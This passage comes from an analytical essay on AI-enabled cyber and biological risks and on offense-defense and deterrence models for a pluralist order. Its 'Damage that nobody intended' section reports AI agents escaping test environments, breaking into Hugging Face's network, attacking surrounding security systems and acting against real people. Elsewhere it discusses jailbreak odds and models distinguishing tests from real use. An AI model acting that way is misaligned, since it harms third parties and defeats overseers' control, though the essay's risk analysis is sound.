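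Several conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such requests. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and it had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond to an intrusion. An error in the setup also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defense agency, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, and said it is not evidence that a model could get past a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The lack of a security team in the test offers some reassurance to a bank with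 people watching its systems day and night, but not to a small water company that has no such team.

In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. In expert-led assessments, GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

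Outside tests suggest this skill is still far from reliable. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the Hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it failed more than a third of the Easy ones and solved none in Elite, the most difficult category.

Some observers suspected Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. On these tests, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding new flaws is less clear. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws on record for 21 large organizations was 262 per cent above its 2025 level, but spending on finding flaws had also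 risen sharply. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, which is heavily checked software. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

The low cost of each run may matter as much as the success rate. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 independent attempts has an 83 per cent chance of at least one success in five tries, and a 97 per cent chance in ten. At $168 a run, ten tries would cost less than $2,000. But this calculation assumes that failure carries no penalty, as in The Last Ones. Against a live security team, one clumsy attempt could alert the defenders and ruin the others.

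### Helping with biological weapons

The evidence on biology is less direct than the evidence on cyberattacks, because AISI can repeatedly attack a simulated network but nobody can release a pathogen as a test. In a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026), 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, about half with help from AI models and the rest with only the internet. Four of those with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the others (6.6 per cent).

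With so few successes, the results are compatible, by a standard approximation, with AI having cut the success rate by three quarters or nearly tripled it. The low rates in both groups do suggest that laboratory work remains hard for novices even when they have good information. Righetti got an elevenfold increase in the number of people able to engineer a virus by assuming that future AI systems would help a great deal in the laboratory. The trial provides no evidence that mid-2025 models helped that much. Nobody seems to have run such a trial with 2026 models.

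Developers' own assessments are more worrying. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, described how several leading developers had added safeguards as a precaution against misuse of their models' biological and chemical knowledge. Four months later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explained that the developers did this because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is much weaker than showing that the models would give such help. Anthropic was more definite about Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched in September 2026, judging that the model reaches the company's threshold for known weapons but not its threshold for novel ones.

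The difference between known and novel weapons matters for the survival of a pluralist order. Most of the epidemics in Righetti's estimates fall well short of devastation, which would presumably take something much worse than known agents. Anthropic's negative finding is therefore the more important of the two, but it is also less certain. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

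### How soon others have the same capability

The companies that run the most capable models can refuse dangerous requests and ban the people who make them, but these controls are imperfect. When OpenAI tested known kinds of trick for getting around its limits on cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new trick had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, someone who tried eight would have about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also monitors accounts, so a persistent attacker might lose access before succeeding.

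The company loses even this control if it releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long such models take to match closed ones. The best open-weight model available in June 2026, China's GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks and from almost seven months earlier on simulated networks. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI has put the lag of open-weight models at about four months. AISI's figures cover only cyber skills, and the lag may differ for biology.

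A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to release the weights the same month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, places the model significantly below the newest leading models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it was still the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

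If the lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) would appear between January and April 2027. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, AISI forecasts that comparable models may appear during 2027. The lag could be longer this time, because AISI measured it against models from before the large jumps of April 2026 and does not claim that open-weight developers will match those jumps as quickly.

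Even if nobody released the weights of a dangerous model, other developers could eventually afford to train their own. If the cost of training a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, it takes log(A/B) / log(r) years to fall from A to B. The table applies this formula, at three illustrative rates, to a capability that initially costs $1 billion to train.

| Fall in training cost per year | Time until it costs $1 million | Cost after seven months |
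|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 6.3 years | $527 million |
| Sixfold | 3.9 years | $352 million |
| Sixteenfold | 2.5 years | $198 million |

At any of these rates, only a rich company or a state could afford to train the capability after seven months. If one of them then released the weights, everyone else would pay only to run the model. AISI puts the cost of one long attempt on a simulated network at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. The number of capable communities could therefore jump from a handful to thousands on the day of a release. If every developer withheld its weights, the increase would take years, but a small community might still afford the training before the end of the decade.

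Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that falling costs also help the leaders. As training becomes more efficient, more developers can reach a given level of capability, while those with the most computing power can reach higher levels than before. The largest developers will therefore tend to discover a dangerous capability first, which gives everyone else some warning. A few months' warning may be enough to repair software, but probably not to develop and distribute a vaccine against an unfamiliar disease.

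### What else an attacker needs

Even a capable model needs other tools to carry out an attack. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built tools around a very small model, and the combination found all nine flaws they had planted in a test program. Without the handmade tools, the same model found none that they could confirm by crashing the program. This matters to an order that wants to limit dangerous models, because people who can build such tools may not need a leading model, and those who cannot may get little use from a model they obtain.

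As AISI notes in its discussion of Zero Energy, an attacker also has to get into the target network and then stay ahead of anyone watching it. Many real networks are easy to enter. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, the NCSC has seen a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers combine automated tools with cheap open models or with other models accessed through illegal resellers. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that some of the tools are free to download and that the attackers are finding old weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, much faster than before, rather than using new flaws.

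In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC predicts that hostile actors will pursue much the same goals with greater speed, scale and efficiency, and does not expect AI to create many new enemies. This would raise the number of capable actors in the survival model, but not the share of people who want to do harm.

For biological weapons, the remaining obstacles include practical laboratory skill and access to materials, some of which suppliers can refuse to sell. If there are many would-be attackers, AI could make a successful attack likely by removing only some of these obstacles, even if almost every attacker still failed. Suppose that an attack has five steps, as in a short version of Sandberg and Nelson's chain, and that an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of completing each. One attacker in 100,000 would then succeed. If AI made two of the steps certain to succeed, one in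 1,000 would. With a thousand attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds would rise from 1 to 63 per cent.

The tests do not measure whether a successful cyberattack could devastate the world. To reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation, an attack would probably have to disable power, water or food supplies in many countries at once and cause physical damage that would take years to repair. Cooling Tower comes closest to measuring this, but it is one small simulation without defenders.

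The harm so far has been far smaller. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and classed 80 of them as nationally significant. Attacks can still do serious damage to those they reach. Engadget mentions a recent AI-powered attack after which some of the British welfare department's online services were down for days. But Britain has survived all of these attacks, and a pluralist order could too.

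On present evidence, AI-assisted hacking looks more like a weapon that hurts one target at a time than a disease that spreads everywhere from a single release. Such weapons are most dangerous when many people use them at once, and releasing an open-weight model makes that more likely because it gives everyone the same new ability on the same day. Defenders get it that day too, but an organization that takes months to repair its systems would be exposed to all the attackers in the meantime.

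### Damage that nobody intended

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could exploit software flaws. During the test, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consulting firm Booz Allen, describes how a model found previously unknown flaws, escaped from its test environment and entered another company's live network. OpenAI wanted its agents to attack software inside the test, but it did not choose Hugging Face as a target.

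OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident and early evidence about GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills as two developments that underscored the growing risks of more capable systems. The company paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its controls.

AISI had a similar failure even though its job is to study such dangers. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes a hacking test in which agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker, and they misused it in a small number of runs. AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened that access and begun monitoring tests in real time. It counts the incident as one of several across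 the field.

OpenAI thinks that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. It has also tried to train later models to stay within their instructions. To check this, it gave two models the hardest tasks from the same evaluation in a simulated environment, where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests that imitated the original conditions, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

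This may be real progress. But if models can often tell a test from real use, good behavior in a test is weaker evidence than it appears. Better training at one company also does little to protect an order in which other communities can download a model and retrain it.

A pluralist order would struggle to prevent such accidents with the rules it already has. A rule against aggression stops or deters people who want to attack, and neither OpenAI nor AISI wanted to attack anyone outside the test. Screening the founders of new communities for dangerous motives would not have helped either. In the survival model, such accidents add to p for every community that runs a capable system, however peaceful.

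Keeping the number of such communities small would not be enough if each were prone to accidents. If ten developers each had a 1 per cent chance per year of losing control with catastrophic results, the annual hazard would be 9.6 per cent, about the same as for the thousand communities with a p of 1 in 10,000. The 1 per cent figure is only illustrative. The break-in at Hugging Face was far from a catastrophe, and a few incidents in one year are not enough to estimate how often a much worse one would happen.

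## Testing whether defense can keep pace with offense

A pluralist order would need few new powers if its members could defend themselves well enough. In the survival model, every attempt at catastrophic offense succeeds and ends the order, but defenses might stop most attempts. A thousand communities, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of making an attempt in a given year, would make about ten attempts in a century. The order would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting the century if defenses stopped 90 per cent of attempts, and a 90 per cent chance if they stopped 99 per cent, without anyone having to forbid projects or inspect laboratories.

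Whether defenses can become that good depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to carry out an attack compared with defending against it. The balance differs between kinds of attack and can change as both sides spend more.

### How the balance changes with investment

Some scholars express the balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object that this definition assumes that $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. They replace the fixed ratio with a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. Success could mean territory captured, missiles that hit their target or flaws found in a program. If S\* is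 the level of success that the attacker wants, their "ratio-for-success" is:

R(D) = D / (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S\*)

A higher R means an easier attack. Higher spending favors offense if R rises as D grows, and defense if R falls. In both cases that Garfinkel and Dafoe model in detail, R first rises and then falls.

For example, half a wall along a border is almost useless because an attacker can go around it, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much. In 1940 Germany invaded France by going around the Maginot Line, a string of fortifications that France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have fared better if both sides had had twice the resources.

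Their model of a ground invasion quantifies the effect. Suppose that a border has ten points where an attacker could break through, that the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to win there, and that no more than one unit of force fits at any point. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. By their formula, if each side has one unit, a force of 0.8 units breaks through. The figure rises to 1.2 with two units each and falls back to 0.8 with four. With five, the defender has half a unit at every point, and even a much larger army could not break through, because it would need more than the one unit that fits at a point.

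Garfinkel and Dafoe call the attacker's early advantage "gap exploitation" and the later stage, in which the defender covers every point well enough to leave no gaps, "defensive saturation."

### A simplified software case

Their second model concerns "zero days", software flaws that an attacker has found but the software's maintainers have not. In a simplified version, a program has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability x, independently of each other, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. On average, the attacker then has 100x(1 − x) usable flaws.

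| Probability that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws the attacker can expect | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 9.5% |

Better tools on both sides help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help the defender. The last column is less encouraging than the middle one, because if a single flaw is enough for a catastrophe, the defender gains almost nothing until it finds nearly all of them. Defenders can improve these odds by building in layers. The Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, for example, exploited four zero days in Windows. If an attacker needs a usable flaw in each of four independent layers and has a 63 per cent chance of finding one in each, the chance that the attack is possible is only 16 per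 cent.

Real software differs from this case in ways that help both attackers and defenders. Developers keep introducing new flaws as they add code. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools would decisively favor defense only if defenders could find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear. But an attacker and a defender using similar AI tools will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender, who can fix flaws the attacker would otherwise have used.

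There is already some evidence of overlap. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has found that a flaw one model can discover is increasingly likely to be discovered by another. From January 2027, Anthropic will therefore give developers 30 days instead of 90 to repair a serious flaw before it publishes the details. When a defender finds a flaw, an attacker may soon find it too, so overlap also puts defenders at risk until they have installed the repair.

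### Where the pattern fails

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce the shift from offense to defense. A fully defended point must be safe. The defender must be able to defend every point fully. At lower levels of spending, there must be gaps the attacker can use. The attack as a whole must achieve something if it succeeds at any one point, and almost nothing if it fails at every point.

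Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target, and the defender fires two at each missile. A quarter of the missiles then get through. If the attacker fires 10 missiles, 2.5 will arrive on average, and if both sides have a hundred times as many weapons, 250 will arrive. The defender could reverse this only by filling the sky with so many interceptors that no path remained open, but they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect growth on both sides to favor the attacker throughout. They are less sure about swarms of armed drones, because defending drones can hover, coordinate and attack several incoming drones in turn, so they might close off the airspace around a target.

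Nuclear missiles are a mature technology, but seven decades of work have not produced a reliable defense against a large attack. If each missile can destroy a city, stopping three-quarters of them would still leave an enormous number of people dead.

### Pandemics and hostile AI

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. In one respect, defending against an epidemic is easier than defending against missiles, because defenders do not need to stop every infection. An epidemic dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would otherwise infect three others, defenders must block more than two-thirds of transmission, and if each would infect ten, more than 90 per cent.

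Speed is the greater difficulty. If an attacker infected 100 people with a disease whose cases double every three days, and nothing slowed its growth, it would reach eight billion people in about 80 days. A vaccine that took 100 days to develop would come too late for most of them. Real epidemics slow as people stay at home and the disease runs out of people to infect, but an attacker could release the disease in many cities at once.

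Vaccines also fit the pattern poorly because each protects against one disease or a few related ones. A program has a limited number of flaws, but nobody knows how many dangerous pathogens a skilled designer could make. An attacker might only need to alter a pathogen until the existing vaccine stopped working. Air filters, good masks and ultraviolet lamps come closer to complete coverage because they work against most airborne diseases, including new ones. However, communities would have to equip most places where people gather before an attack began. Defense against pandemics might eventually catch up, but attackers could keep their early advantage until the world's buildings were refitted.

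The model applies even less clearly to a hostile AI system. Such a system could search for software flaws, in which case the analysis of zero days applies. It could also deceive or bribe people, and defenders have no fixed list of those weaknesses to work through. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave even ordinary deception, such as fraudulent emails, to future work. Their formula also takes the attacker's investment as given, but an AI system could increase its investment during the attack by gaining control of more computers.

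Defenders would have advantages too. They would start with far more computing power, and they could use AI systems of similar ability to find many of the same weaknesses. But those systems would not protect a community if they had the same fault that made the attacker hostile, since it might then be relying on a copy of the attacker.

### The least protected community

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat the defender as a single actor, but a pluralist order has many defenders who make their own decisions. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each citizen owns a wedge of land and decides how high to build the dike along its edge. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods everyone. Hirshleifer called this kind of protection a weakest-link good, because everyone's safety depends on whoever does least.

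As in the survival model, small chances of failure add up across many communities. If each of a thousand communities is 99.9 per cent likely to guard its most dangerous laboratory properly, the chance that all of them do is only 37 per cent.

Some defenses are instead what Hirshleifer called best-shot goods, where only the greatest single effort counts. If one community designs a vaccine and shares the recipe, the other 999 do not need to design one. Blocking transmission lies in between, since an outbreak can die out even if some communities do little, but those communities may keep reintroducing the disease to the rest. A community that secures its own power station keeps its lights on whether or not its neighbors do the same.

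On Hirshleifer's island of Anarchia, people have little temptation to leave dike-building to others, because the others cannot make up for a low dike. He found that large groups neglect such weakest-link goods less than they neglect ordinary public goods, where each contribution adds to the total. But people still build only as high as their least willing neighbor. In an order that protects differences in values and wealth, that neighbor may be very poor or may not believe a flood is coming. Richer communities could pay for a poor one's dike, and would benefit from doing so, but money will not help if a community refuses the work on principle.

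In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) find a similar gap between companies. Some, such as Google, search their own software for flaws and repair them quickly. Others, which they call "trailing-edge organizations", run old software, have too few security staff and install updates late. In a British government survey they cite, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is little reassurance for such organizations, because it assumes that defenders increase their spending along with attackers. If the attacker in the software case finds 90 per cent of flaws while the defender still finds 10 per cent, the attacker can expect to have 81 usable flaws instead of 9.

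Many of these organizations have survived because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Murphy and Stone call this security by obscurity, and they expect it to end as AI makes each additional attack cheaper. They also describe how careless organizations can harm careful ones. When researchers disclosed the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, the repair was simple, but users of industrial control systems containing the faulty code had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to update them, and some manufacturers had gone out of business.

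Organizations have weak incentives to catch up, since other people bear much of the damage. The 2017 WannaCry attack spread through computers that lacked an update released two months earlier. It caused more than $4 billion in losses and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, although victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom.

When leading organizations find and repair flaws, they can leave slower ones worse off. Attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was, and AI shortens the time they need to exploit it. One of the two authors used an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working from the published descriptions and the history of changes to the code. An organization that waits two months to install a repair may therefore be in more danger than if nobody had found the flaw, even though one that installs it the same day is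 safer.

### Who received the first defenses

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. It let about 50 partners use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to look for flaws in important software. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom and Cisco, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organizations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

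In about the first six weeks of the search, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the main limit on progress had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and repairing them. By the end of July the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software between April and October. About 33,000 of the flaws in these two counts were serious.

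Repairs have been much slower. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports just over 9,300 patches released by October, or about one for every 14 flaws. The figures come from only 33 organizations, so the true totals are probably higher. If software had 100 flaws and a defender found 90 but repaired only 7 per cent of those, an equally skilled attacker would still find about 84 usable flaws, compared with 9 if the defender had repaired all 90.

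VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical. The security company examined a separate list of 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported, and only 217 were marked as fixed. Between September and early November, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Some fixes may be missing from the list, and some findings are not real problems. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about their software. Of the 442 flaws VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, it knew of only two that attackers had used, so the delay in fixing flaws had not yet led to many known attacks.

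The head start may also have been short. If open-weight models had trailed the best closed models at hacking by four to seven months, as they had recently, anyone could have downloaded a comparable model starting sometime between August and November, when most of the known flaws were still unfixed. Even if the lag was longer this time, giving defenders a head start works only if they can fix the flaws before attackers catch up.

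The choice of partners raises a different problem for a pluralist order. One company, Anthropic, decided which organizations would receive the strongest tools first, and it began with some of the largest technology firms. This was a reasonable way to protect the most people quickly, because a repair to Apple's software reaches everyone who installs the update. But a community that wrote its own software would have benefited little. In October, Anthropic widened access through three tiers. Security teams, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure can apply for the first. The least restricted tier, for testing systems such as power grids, is open only to a small group that Anthropic vets with the United States government. Communities that distrust that government, or are distrusted by it, would have to protect their own power grids with weaker tools.

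### The program of favoring defense

Several writers have proposed deliberately speeding up defensive technology. Bostrom called an early version of this idea differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. The order of invention can matter even if people eventually invent everything that can be invented. People would be much safer if they learned to filter airborne viruses out of buildings ten years before anyone could easily engineer one than if they learned to do so afterward.

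Any willing community in a pluralist order can work on the defensive half of this program, such as better filters or safer software, without anyone's permission. The other half, slowing a dangerous technology, requires every capable community to hold back, including those that disagree about the danger, so somebody must have the power to force them to.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, mostly emphasizes the first half. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) proposes "d/acc", a form of technological acceleration in which the "d" can stand for defense or decentralization, among other things. He favors better protection against airborne disease, more secure software and tools that help people judge what is true, and he prefers defenses that people can use without trusting a central authority. Part of his argument is the political claim that people can refuse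 to be ruled where defense is easy. He cites Switzerland, whose mountains helped its people keep governing themselves. If he is right, defensive technology would protect a pluralist order against conquest as well as devastation, and would give its members less reason to fear a first strike.

Buterin, one of the best-known advocates of decentralized defense, has also considered other measures. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he discussed making people legally liable for harm done with AI. If defense fell behind and stronger action were needed, he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give people time to prepare. Such a pause would be effective only if no community opted out.

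*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues for resilience over nonproliferation. They argue that nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI systems in few hands, is hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build such systems is widespread and training costs keep falling. They add that it concentrates power in the few companies or governments allowed to hold them, and that if society relies on keeping a model away from bad actors, a single leak can leave it without protection. Resilience means strengthening defenses where attacks do their damage, regardless of who carries them out or which model they use. An email filter, for instance, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it.

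This argument suits a pluralist order well, since communities can become more resilient without inspecting each other. Resilience can also keep a disaster below the level of devastation. Food stores and spare transformers would not prevent a cyberattack on power supplies, but they could limit the country's hardship to a month instead of a decade.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where harm comes in a series of smaller attacks, so that society can learn from the early ones and improve its defenses. Their account also assumes that AI will spread through society slowly enough for institutions to adapt. The experience with Glasswing partly supports them, because finding flaws did little good where nobody had the capacity to repair them. But it also counts against them, because institutions have so far adapted much more slowly than the models have improved. Resilience helps least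 against a disease that could spread around the world from its first release, since there may be no smaller attack to learn from.

### Technologies that may always favor attack

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that mainly works to prevent human extinction from AI. Barnett and Scher doubt that defense can be enough, because some technologies are much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against. Their main example is biological weapons. If powerful AI systems spread to everyone, including people whom no threat of punishment would deter, defenders would need an adequate defense against every such weapon. If there were five kinds, and defense had an independent 80 per cent chance of keeping pace with each, it would have only a 33 per cent chance of keeping pace with all five.

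Garfinkel and Dafoe's work does not rule this out. Their four conditions are enough for defense to gain the advantage eventually, but a given technology may not meet them. Bostrom's "easy nukes" would be an extreme case. No known defense could protect every city against people who can build a nuclear bomb at home, and a richer society that spent more on both bombs and defenses would be no safer.

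The objection shows that favoring defense could fail, but gives less reason to think that it will. Biological defense is expensive and slow, but it has had little of the money and urgency that a serious attack would bring. Barnett and Scher concede that faster work on defense could avoid some risks. They also think such work would be more viable alongside strong controls on the supply of materials for dangerous technologies, though these controls would probably need much more government involvement. One of their examples is monitoring DNA synthesis, which could reduce some biological risks at small cost.

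Their agenda includes the question of what long-term success would look like, "for instance, eventually leading to a stable multipolar world" (one with many independent powers), but doesn't answer it. For software, success would mean that developers find and repair nearly all flaws before releasing a program, and that updates install themselves even in communities that pay no attention to security. For pandemics, it would mean that most shared buildings clean their air well enough to stop an unknown disease from spreading. Both seem physically possible, and communities could achieve them while remaining very different from one another. It is much harder to describe a comparable defense against nuclear missiles, or against an AI system more capable than any the defenders have.

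## Testing whether deterrence, alliances or distance would suffice

No country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Many strategists attribute this partly to deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate. Communities in a pluralist order could threaten each other in the same way without a central guard.

### What deterrence requires

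A threat of punishment works only if the victims can tell who attacked them, the attacker values something they can destroy or take away, and they still have the means to retaliate. If the victims have a 50 per cent chance of identifying the attacker, and their weapons have an independent 50 per cent chance of surviving, the attacker faces a one-in-four chance of punishment. The threatened loss must be more than four times the gain to deter the attack.

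The threat of punishment has little effect on Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, or on accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. It might make communities more careful with dangerous systems, but a community that wrongly believes its system is safe will see no need for more care.

Other attacks have no clear author. People might mistake an engineered disease for a natural one, or notice it only after it had spread to many countries. Hackers can work through hijacked computers in a third community, perhaps to get that community blamed. Retaliating against the wrong community would start the war that deterrence was meant to prevent.

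Even very effective deterrence may leave too much danger. In the earlier example of a thousand communities, deterrence alone would have to remove about 99 per cent of the risk, the same share as defense would, and that would have to include most of the accidents.

A pluralist order also limits what its members may threaten. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to destroy whole cities, but a community that starts a war also contains children and people who opposed the attack. If the shared rules are side constraints, nobody may kill these people to punish their leaders. The attacked community could still destroy the attacker's weapons or seize its leaders, but an attacker may fear this much less than the loss of its cities.

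### Attacks made out of fear

Threats can also make an attack more likely. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis examined how a state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbors less safe, so that they arm as well. He argued that the danger is greatest when attack has the advantage over defense and states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Biology and AI come close to this case. A laboratory may study a virus to make a vaccine or a weapon, and a model that finds software flaws can help people repair or exploit them.

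The fear is strongest when a first strike would leave the other side unable to respond. Suppose a community values peace at 100, a successful first strike at 80 and being struck first at 0. It does better to strike if it thinks its neighbor is more than 20 per cent likely to be about to attack. If the neighbor could retaliate, so that striking first was worth only 10, the community would do better to strike only if it thought that likelihood was above 90 per cent.

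Bostrom calls the first situation a "safe first strike". The United States and the Soviet Union largely escaped it by the mid-1960s, when both had weapons that could survive an attack. Before then, American war plans leaned much more toward striking first in a crisis. Missile submarines helped most, because an attacker had little chance of finding them all. Keeping bombers constantly in the air was another method, but it was expensive and made accidents more likely. Missiles could also be protected in silos, but a large number of them could threaten the other side with a first strike.

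Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Leaders with ordinary motives might then have started a nuclear war because they feared that the other side would. The possibility of a safe first strike is therefore dangerous even where very few actors have the weapons. If only one capable actor in a million wanted to destroy civilization, a handful of capable actors would probably not include one who did, but any of them might strike first out of fear.

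*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the value of surviving weapons in a formula. A first strike becomes worthwhile when the prize for winning is worth more than:

V\* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

Here I is the cost of the attack, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the probability that the attack destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth at least 12 when π is 90 per cent, 102 when it is 50 per cent and 910 when it is 10 per cent.

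AI could raise π. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses fears that AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defense. The political scientist James Fearon replies that states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome. He may be right, but Rendall et al. point out that even unjustified fears can make states quick to attack in a crisis. AI capabilities are also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might go to war expecting to win.

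Having many neighbors gives a community more reason to strike first but makes a safe strike harder. If a community has 100 neighbors and each has a 0.25 per cent chance of attacking it this year, the chance that at least one does is 22 per cent. By the earlier reckoning, that would be enough to justify striking first, although no single neighbor looks dangerous. But a safe strike would have to disarm all 100. Even with a 95 per cent chance of disarming each one, the chance of disarming them all is less than 1 per cent. Communities that keep their means of retaliation separate and well hidden can therefore make a first strike unattractive to a clear-thinking attacker.

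### When a stronger offense might help

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that most scholars are only partly right to conclude that states are worse off when attackers have the advantage. In their model, two identical states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. War eliminates the loser, while the winner takes everything in dispute and no longer needs an army.

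In the simplest version, each state has resources of 1 per period and spends *a* of them on arms. In peace the two states share disputed benefits worth *v*. A winner takes all of *v*, gains *s* per period from ruling the loser's territory and bears a war cost of *c*. Each state values the next period at δ times the present one. It follows from these payoffs that attacking a peaceful neighbor is worthwhile only if the probability of winning exceeds:

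[δ(1 − *a*) + *v*/2] / [*v* − *c* + δ(1 + *s*)]

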